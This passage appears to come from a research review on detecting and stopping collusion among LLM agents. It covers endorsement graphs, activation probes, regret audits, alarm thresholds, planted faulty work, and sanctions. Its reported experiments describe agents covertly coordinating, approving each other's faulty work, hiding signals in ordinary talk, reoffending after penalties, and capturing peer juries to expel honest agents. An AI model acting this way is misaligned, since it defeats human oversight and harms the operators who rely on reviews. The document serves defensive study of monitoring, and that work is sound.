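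Tao and colleagues also report results for teams of 10 and 20 agents. The three accuracies for 20 agents are 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0%, the same as the five-agent averages for DeepSeek-V3.1. The match may be a copying error, so the figures are poor evidence that the method works in larger teams.

The largest gap in the evidence is about attackers that adapt. The attackers in these experiments followed instructions to endorse each other in the conversation the auditor was reading. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might imitate honest reasoning or add misleading messages to avoid detection through the graph.

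### Community detection is not a conductance test

GroupGuard uses community detection and doesn't measure conductance. Attackers could defeat a conductance test by endorsing honest agents too, but this wouldn't lower GroupGuard's loyalty score, which ignores support for outsiders. For the same reason, the score can't distinguish a closed ring from two agents that support everyone.

Five agents are too few to test conductance. Suppose the two attackers are linked to each other, the three honest agents are all linked to one another, and each attacker is also linked to a different honest agent. The attackers' conductance is 2 / 4, or 0.50, while pairs of honest agents have 0.60 or 0.67. If the attackers have four of the six possible links to honest agents instead of two, their conductance rises to 4 / 6, or 0.67, the same as the lowest value for an honest pair.

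Published conductance tests on language-model agents are hard to find and may not exist. The nearest work is on reputation systems. *TrustFlow* (2026) spreads reputation along the links between agents. In its experiment, two malicious agents created 148 outgoing links but ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50. This is a fairly easy case because any agent can create outgoing links by itself. Colluders that also receive endorsements would be harder to keep at a low rank.

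*Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of 5 to 10 Sybils that preferred to call on each other's services. A ranking based only on usage gave the group the most weight, and one that also considered competence gave it substantially less. However, the simulation made the Sybils slightly slower and riskier than average, so the second ranking could lower their weight for poor service without detecting collusion.

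### Following a conversation over time

Other graph-based detectors look at how messages spread. Zhou and colleagues designed GUARDIAN to find hallucinations and injected errors without needing labelled examples of attacks. Its neural network learns to reconstruct the agents' messages and links at each step of a discussion. GUARDIAN treats the agents that the network reconstructs worst as anomalies and removes the most anomalous one before the next step.

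This approach is less suited to detecting collusion that has become routine. If two agents have approved each other's work in every round, the network can easily learn to reproduce that pattern, and an honest agent that suddenly objects might look anomalous instead.

Detectors of this kind can also misclassify victims as attackers. In a worked example from *PropGuard* (2026), the attackers had risk scores of about 1 in all three rounds. The honest agents' scores started at 0 but rose to between 0.62 and 0.93 by the third round, after the attackers had influenced them. PropGuard traces harmful messages back to the earliest round in which they appeared. An endorsement graph likewise needs the date of each endorsement, because an honest agent may endorse a false claim only after the colluders have spread it.

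### Measuring who gains

A monitor can also look at what the agents' actions achieve. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for three cooperative tasks: scheduling meetings, assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients. Each task has a known reward for every combination of actions, so a monitor can calculate an agent's regret, which is the most the agent could have earned by changing only its own action, minus what it earned.

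The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If the other agents could each have earned 0.3 more and the suspects only 0.1 more, the advantage is 0.2. A positive value means the suspects did better for themselves than the others did.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with runs where all agents used a public one. When the pair had no instruction to collude, the coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about one time in three. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of 19 models, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The secret channel also gave the pair more opportunity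 to talk, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication.

The agents' messages poorly predicted their actions. A judge model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. In the runs without an instruction, the rating rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19 models. Across models, the change in rating correlated weakly and negatively with the change in advantage, with or without the instruction. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A graph built from messages would make those agents appear more collusive than their actions were.

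An operator who watches only the team's overall performance can also miss collusion. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared resources. Coalitions that included this agent could serve their own interests while the system's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without collusion.

Regret-based auditing assumes that the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition, so it can't replace a search for colluders. It is better suited to checking a group that a graph has flagged. It also requires a way to calculate what each agent could have earned, which is rarely available in code review.

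### Reading the models' internal activations

An operator with access to the models' internals can use probes to look for collusion. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test probes on groups of agents.

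In its main task, four agents discuss a decision and then vote. In half of the runs, some of the agents have agreed in a private channel to steer the vote. A probe gives each agent a score, and several rules combine these into a score for the group. One of them, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Like a graph method, this rule looks for a group that differs from the rest, but it assumes that the number of colluders is known.

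Another rule measures how similar the agents' activations are. Earlier researchers used a comparable test to find Sybils in federated learning, where many computers train one model together.

Rose and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random colluding run above a random honest one. On the main task, AUROC reached 1.00 for all four models tested. In a blackjack task, one agent hid the card count in ordinary table talk and its partner used the count to place bets. The best rule for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on this task. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversations and was given examples from the main task, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

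Detection was weaker on six new kinds of task, including sabotaged code review. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best rule detected 38% of colluding runs when limited to flagging at most 1% of honest runs.

The probes did even worse when agents colluded without being asked to. Rose and colleagues recreated Shi and colleagues' environment, in which two agents judge each other's work. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of the five rules had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were at chance. A judge model that read the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections found collusive reasoning in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds.

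Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested their own probe on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. It also performed at chance, but a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because those agents had discussed the arrangement openly. The two findings needn't conflict, since they come from different sets of runs and agents may make a deal in their messages without mentioning it when they explain a verdict. It is therefore worth reading the agents' messages before developing probes.

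### Colluders, refusers and honest partners

Mohsin and Rahman argue that the near-perfect scores of collusion probes come largely from how researchers test them. In the earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent had one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction, whatever the agent then decided to do.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions with three to eight agents each, and 1,476 more about whether to merge a code change. Some agents were given the instruction to collude with a note that they had declined, and they refused in the private channel. Others coordinated privately for an honest purpose. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a detector called AcMAS from its published description. It looks for activations that differ from those of normal agents, and the table shows how often it flagged each kind of agent.

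| Agents | What they received | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | Instruction to collude and a private channel | 88% |
| Refusers | The same, plus a note that they had declined | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | An honest purpose and a private channel | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | Nothing extra | 19% |

AcMAS mostly detects whether an agent received extra instructions, as comparisons with agents that refused to collude and agents that coordinated honestly show. It looks useful when colluders are compared only with ordinary agents. The NARCBench method had the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.46 for telling colluders from agents that refused, which is no better than chance.

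Adding refusers and honest coordinators to the training data seemed to solve this. The new probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had never acted on their instruction.

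A probe can partly detect an agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions that let them choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. The probe still reached 0.73 with the instruction removed. It was much weaker as an alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators.

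A probe that detects a collusive instruction can still be useful if the operator can't see it, for example because an attacker has hidden it in the agent's input. Probes may also detect goals that come from training. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue a collusive goal without any instruction, and the 86% probe separated them almost perfectly from honest agents. But at its original threshold, the probe also raised an alarm in 21% to 28% of runs without such agents.

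GroupGuard's evaluation has the same weakness as the earlier probe tests. All the attackers had a secret mission, and the other agents had only ordinary roles. The results therefore don't show whether GroupGuard would clear two honest agents that work closely together, or an agent that received the mission and refused it.

### Attempts, successes and what the label contains

A test also has to define what counts as detecting collusion. Of the 1,000 collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committee task, 412 succeeded, meaning that every colluder voted for the option they were promoting. If a test counts only successes and scores each run after the vote, a detector can rely on the votes alone. A rule that flagged any run with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. Judge models that read the conversation had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote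 but 0.67 before it.

Mohsin and Rahman count every attempt at collusion and score it before the vote. This makes the task much harder for any monitor that relies on public messages, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before voting. They built the best detector they could from the positions each agent took in public, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On code review, it caught 36%. A graph of supportive messages would have contained little more evidence.

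An endorsement graph built from verdicts has a different version of this problem in Shi and colleagues' environment, where mutual acceptance is itself the label for collusion. A graph built from those acceptances will "detect" collusion by definition. A fair test needs a separate source for the label, such as a record of which agents agreed to collude. Another option is to build the graph from early episodes and use it to predict which agents will wrongly approve faulty work in later ones.

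The graph should also face honest agents that resemble colluders. Mohsin and Rahman's comparison groups suggest which ones to include:

- Partners that talk privately and often approve each other's work because it is good.
- Agents that openly prefer the same option, such as a particular coding style, and so tend to support the same proposals.
- Agents that received an invitation to collude and turned it down. A graph of messages would link them to the colluders, while a graph of approvals might not.

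Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many honest runs. Mohsin and Rahman's main test had 1,900 honest runs, so a rate of 1% meant 19 false alarms. NARCBench's six new kinds of task had only 36 honest runs in total, so a single false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3%.

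## Setting an alarm threshold and responding to a flag

Suppose an operator runs a detector on 10,000 groups of agents, of which 100 collude, and the detector flags 80% of colluding groups and 5% of innocent ones. It then flags 80 colluding groups and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are correct.

Most flags are wrong because innocent groups outnumber colluding ones by 99 to 1. The detector flags 80% of colluding groups and 5% of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of collusion by 16. This raises them from 1:99 to 16:99, or about a 14% chance. If half the groups colluded, 94% of the same detector's flags would be right.

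Even when many agents collude, groups made up entirely of colluders can be rare. If six agents in a team of 20 collude, only 15 of the 4,845 possible groups of four, or 0.3%, contain only colluders. Another 280 groups contain three colluders and one honest agent, so even a well-founded flag on a group doesn't show that every member is colluding.

A sensitivity of 80% may also be too optimistic. In a small test in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-4o judged agents' proposals and caught between 10% and 50% of attacks, depending on the kind, at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, only 2% to 9% of flags in the example would be correct. GPT-4o did not use a graph, and each figure comes from about ten attacks, so these results are only a rough warning. GroupGuard caught more attackers but also flagged about 15% of honest agents, so about 6% of its flags in the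 example would be correct.

The number of flags doesn't show how many groups collude. If the false-positive rate were 5.75% instead of 5%, the operator would expect 575 flags among 10,000 innocent groups instead of 500. To estimate the base rate of collusion, the operator has to investigate a random sample of all groups, including unflagged ones.

Flags can also have causes other than collusion or chance. Google DeepMind used an analysis of a million coding-agent tasks to build a monitor. Most of the incidents flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding their instructions, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

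### Matching the threshold to the consequence

A detector that is right 14% of the time is good enough to trigger a cheap check and far too unreliable to justify suspending anyone. Let p be the probability that a group colludes, B the benefit of acting against a colluding group, and C the cost of acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

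If the benefit of finding a colluding group is 36 times the loss from a wasted check, the operator should check any group whose probability of colluding is above 1/37, or 2.7%. If wrongly suspending a group does as much harm as leaving a colluding one in place, the operator should suspend a group only when that probability is above 50%.

To see which thresholds these probabilities correspond to, suppose the detector scores each group, and the scores of innocent and colluding groups follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 80% and 5% above. The table shows what happens as the operator raises the threshold.

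| Innocent groups flagged | Colluding groups flagged | Flags that are right | Probability of collusion just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 (20%) | 95 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 495 (5%) | 80 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 99 (1%) | 56 | 36% | 13% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 27 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 11 | 92% | 83% |

The last column is the one to compare with C / (B + C), because a small change in the threshold affects only the groups near it. The original threshold suits a check that takes little effort. Suspension would need the threshold in the fourth row, which misses 73 of the 100 colluding groups.

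*VeriLoop* (2026), a system that checks the output of AI research agents, treats reliable and unreliable warnings differently in this way. Its tests used nine clean projects and seven defective ones. When the system blocked every project with a numerical warning, it passed only seven of the nine clean projects. When it instead sent projects with those warnings to another AI model for an audit, it passed all nine clean projects and caught all seven defective ones. The tests illustrate the design, but 16 projects provide little evidence about error rates elsewhere.

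The strict thresholds in the table depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption. Innocent teams that work closely together may get extreme scores far more often than a bell curve predicts. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate on groups it has good reason to consider honest. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to test about 3,000 such groups with no false alarms.

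The follow-up on flagged groups needs evidence from outside the graph. If a second graph-based detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 64 colluding groups and 25 innocent ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a legitimate team that looks closed to one detector is likely to look closed to the other.

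### Rechecking the approved work

The operator should first have someone outside the group recheck a sample of the work its members approved. This shows whether they approved bad work, which the graph can't show.

In the earlier example of code review, a quarter of submissions are faulty, and honest reviewers approve 20% of the faulty ones and 70% of all submissions. About 7% of the work they approve is therefore faulty, compared with 25% in a group that approves everything. Suppose the operator rechecks 40 approved submissions per flagged group and keeps investigating if at least seven are faulty. The operator would then keep investigating 90% of groups that approve everything and 2% of honest ones. Of the 575 flagged groups, about 72 colluding and 11 honest ones would remain, so 87% of the groups still under investigation would be colluding.

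Careful colluders are harder to catch this way. If only one in ten submissions is faulty, 2.5% of the work honest reviewers approve is faulty, compared with 10% of the work colluders approve. A cut-off of four faulty approvals in 40 then keeps about 2% of honest groups flagged, as before, but only 58% of colluding ones.

These calculations assume that the recheck finds every fault and that the innocent groups review as well as anyone else. Some innocent groups will have been flagged because their members run on the same model and miss the same faults. Their approved work will look worse than average, unless the rechecker also runs on that model and misses those faults too. It is safer to recheck with executable tests, people or a different model.

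The rechecker shouldn't know whose work it is reading. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that oversight breaks down if a monitor hides failures in order to protect another AI model. Mixing in work from groups the detector did not flag helps conceal which group is under suspicion and provides a comparison. An agent outside the group can make the final decision. When Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, the agents reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

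A clean recheck doesn't prove that the reviewers did their job, so the operator should also check whether they opened the evidence before approving.

### Reassigning reviewers at random

If the approved work turns out to be bad, or the result is unclear, the operator can assign the group's future reviews at random. The graph contains only the reviews that took place, and in a closed group most of those are by fellow members. Random assignment shows what outsiders think of the group's work and how its members review outsiders' work.

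Suppose the members approve 96% of each other's work. Outsiders should approve it about as often if it is that good, but only about 70% of the time if it is ordinary. The operator could collect 20 outside reviews and treat 17 or fewer approvals as a warning. This rule would catch 96% of groups with ordinary work and wrongly catch 4% of those with excellent work.

Suspects should still review some of each other's work, so that the operator can compare their reviews with outsiders' reviews of similar work from the same period. In a small team, random assignment produces enough of these reviews. With six suspects among 20 agents, 5 of the 19 possible reviewers for each suspect's work are fellow suspects, so they do about a quarter of the reviews.

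Reassignment also limits the damage while the investigation continues, and it does little harm to an innocent group. But outsiders may reject good work because they don't understand it, especially if the group's members are specialists. A gap between insiders' and outsiders' judgments is therefore a reason to run a test in which the operator knows the right answer.

### Planting faulty work

The operator can distinguish colluders from honest reviewers with a blind spot by using the test described earlier, which plants the same faulty work under different names. The test also identifies lenient reviewers, which approve faulty work under any name. Neither the graph nor a recheck of past work lets the operator change the name while keeping the work the same.

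Suppose the operator prepares 20 faulty pieces of similar difficulty and puts a partner's name on ten chosen at random and an outsider's name on the rest. A reviewer approves all ten pieces with the partner's name and two with the outsider's. If the name made no difference, a split favouring the partner this strongly would happen about once in 2,800 tests.

The planted work has to resemble real submissions, or agents may recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Colluders that can talk to each other may also notice that the supposed author never wrote the planted piece. Altering a partner's real submission before it reaches the reviewer makes the test harder to notice. The system must block planted work from going live, whatever the reviewer decides.

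Cahyono took agents that were already accepting each other's summaries and repaired their message channel, telling them that complete logs would now fit. Cahyono then made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. The colluding agents accepted 0 of 45 faulty pieces of work on GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 2 of 45 on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Agents with no memory of colluding accepted none.

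On a graph of approvals, these pairs would have looked like obvious colluders, yet they rejected almost all bad work as soon as they could check it properly. The right response was to repair the channel. It is less clear how much the repair itself helped, because the same faults were never planted while the channel was broken. The samples are also small, and even zero acceptances in 45 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 6%.

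### What stops agents that have started colluding

Once the evidence points to collusion, the obvious responses are to remove the reward for it, punish it or separate the partners. Cahyono tested all of these in 1,325 runs on the same three models. The experiment saved 15 histories per model, each at the pair's second mutual acceptance, and resumed each history several times with one change each time. The table shows the share of the next four or five episodes in which both agents accepted work without the complete log.

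| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
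| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward had started the collusion, but the agents mostly kept colluding after reading the notice that rewards had stopped. Pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept each other's summaries persisted about as much as pairs that had drifted into doing so.

The penalty was a weak test of punishment because it took only 10 of the 20 points that each agent earned when both accepted correct work. Collusion therefore earned fewer points than before, but still more than mutual rejection, which earned nothing. For GPT-6-Luna, the message naming the violation had a much larger effect than the lost points alone.

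While the reward continued, replacing one colluder often led to new collusion. Within five episodes, the remaining colluder and the newcomer had accepted each other's work at least twice in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 13 of 15 with Gemini and all 15 with DeepSeek. Pairs of two new agents did so in 2, 4 and 15 of 15 runs, respectively. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

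An operator that separates two colluders should therefore avoid giving each a new permanent partner. Drawing a new reviewer for every piece of work would give any one pair less shared history, though Cahyono did not test this.

When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so mutual acceptance fell to zero. But the remaining colluder still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. A graph that keeps only mutual links would no longer show the problem, so the operator has to keep watching approvals in each direction.

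Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history once the reward had stopped. With the reward still in place, DeepSeek pairs soon went back to colluding in most episodes. When Cahyono deleted only one part of the memory (past messages, private reflections or the reasons for verdicts), collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. An operator should wipe the whole memory, but save a copy first, because it may be the best evidence of what happened.

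These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases, announcing the end of the reward nearly stopped the collusion, leaving it in 1 of 25 episodes.

### Restricting agents

Restrictions come last because they can stop useful work and harm the users of innocent agents. Even when they are needed, they can be narrow. An agent that approves its partners' faulty work may still write good code, so the operator can revoke its permission to approve work and let it keep writing code.

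*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other agents reduce their dealings with an offender in proportion to a verified breach, then restore them once the offender has made amends. The proposal draws on a human example in which members of a band shunned an offender until he rejoined the group. The paper acknowledges that it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an AI agent's later behaviour.

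Some evidence suggests that punishing an agent doesn't stop it from reoffending. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents running on Grok models, where agents could report thefts, assaults and other crimes. In one study, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of 57 sanctions, typically within one simulated hour. Most of the exceptions came just before the simulation ended, when there was little time left to reoffend.

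One agent, Anchor, received 54 of those sanctions. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Agents could also still expect to gain from crime. For intimidation, an offender gained an estimated 80 points of influence and lost an estimated 210 if a report was proved. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was at most about 69 points. The penalty would have had to exceed roughly 240 points for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

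Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so an operator should hide who raised an alarm. The operator should also make the misconduct impossible, for example by blocking an agent's approvals, rather than expect the agent to learn from a penalty. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues had the software refuse every criminal action, no crimes took place, though Anchor kept attempting them.

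### Who decides

The party that imposes restrictions can abuse them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform, kept the only log and judged every report. When that organisation was honest, no crimes took place.

In another set of runs, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the records and filed false reports against agents of the other two organisations. It upheld all 55 false reports, and each one led to a sanction against an innocent agent. It upheld none of the 42 complaints about the 71 crimes its own agents had committed.

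The agents did little to protect themselves. Agents in the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents.

When all three organisations kept and checked the record, the same scripted cheating led to no crimes, and all 55 false reports failed. An agent's action took effect only if the two organisations other than its own accepted it, and a report against an agent counted as proved only if those two confirmed it.

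The researchers say that outcome followed from the design, and two of the three researchers helped create the protocol they were testing. The rule would fail if both of the other organisations lied about an agent. The dishonest organisation never tried to block valid actions by others, so the study doesn't show how well the arrangement handles obstruction.

A shared record would stop a marketplace's owner from inventing approvals to incriminate a competitor's agents, but it can't show whether a real approval was a favour. To decide that, the parties need a judge who can examine the work and run the tests described above.

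Letting the agents judge each other is risky when many of them collude. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the Google DeepMind paper *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* had 100 agents work on 71 conjectures, as did the company's study described earlier. When the agents had no tools for governing themselves, 44% to 50% of their proofs were fraudulent. With the tools, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents. But when about half the agents formed a dishonest coalition, they could win control of the peer juries and expel honest agents. Two other kinds of jury, independent ones and ones with a designated policing role, were harder to capture.

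The table shows why a coalition of that size is so dangerous. It gives the probability that colluders hold the majority on a jury, assuming the jury is a random sample of a large population and decides by majority vote.

| Colluders among all agents | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries help only if colluders are a minority. Even then, a coalition that can keep bringing cases will eventually get a favourable jury. If 30% of agents are colluders and each jury has five members, the coalition has an 83% chance of controlling at least one of ten juries. Each honest agent it expels also increases its share of the remaining agents.

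Requiring a unanimous verdict makes it harder to convict innocent agents, but also guilty ones. If half the agents collude, a jury of five has only a 3% chance of consisting entirely of colluders, but a 97% chance of including at least one, who can block the conviction of a partner. Choosing jurors from outside the population they judge is safer, and an operator that runs all the agents can easily do this.

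Reasons unrelated to the evidence may also make agents hesitate to punish one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had agents vote on laws for a simulated fishery that could not always feed everyone. The same law for exiling members passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal was deferred until a future crisis. The comparison is loose because those agents were choosing whom to sacrifice rather than punishing misconduct, but the result is still a reason to set the penalties for collusion before there is a suspect.
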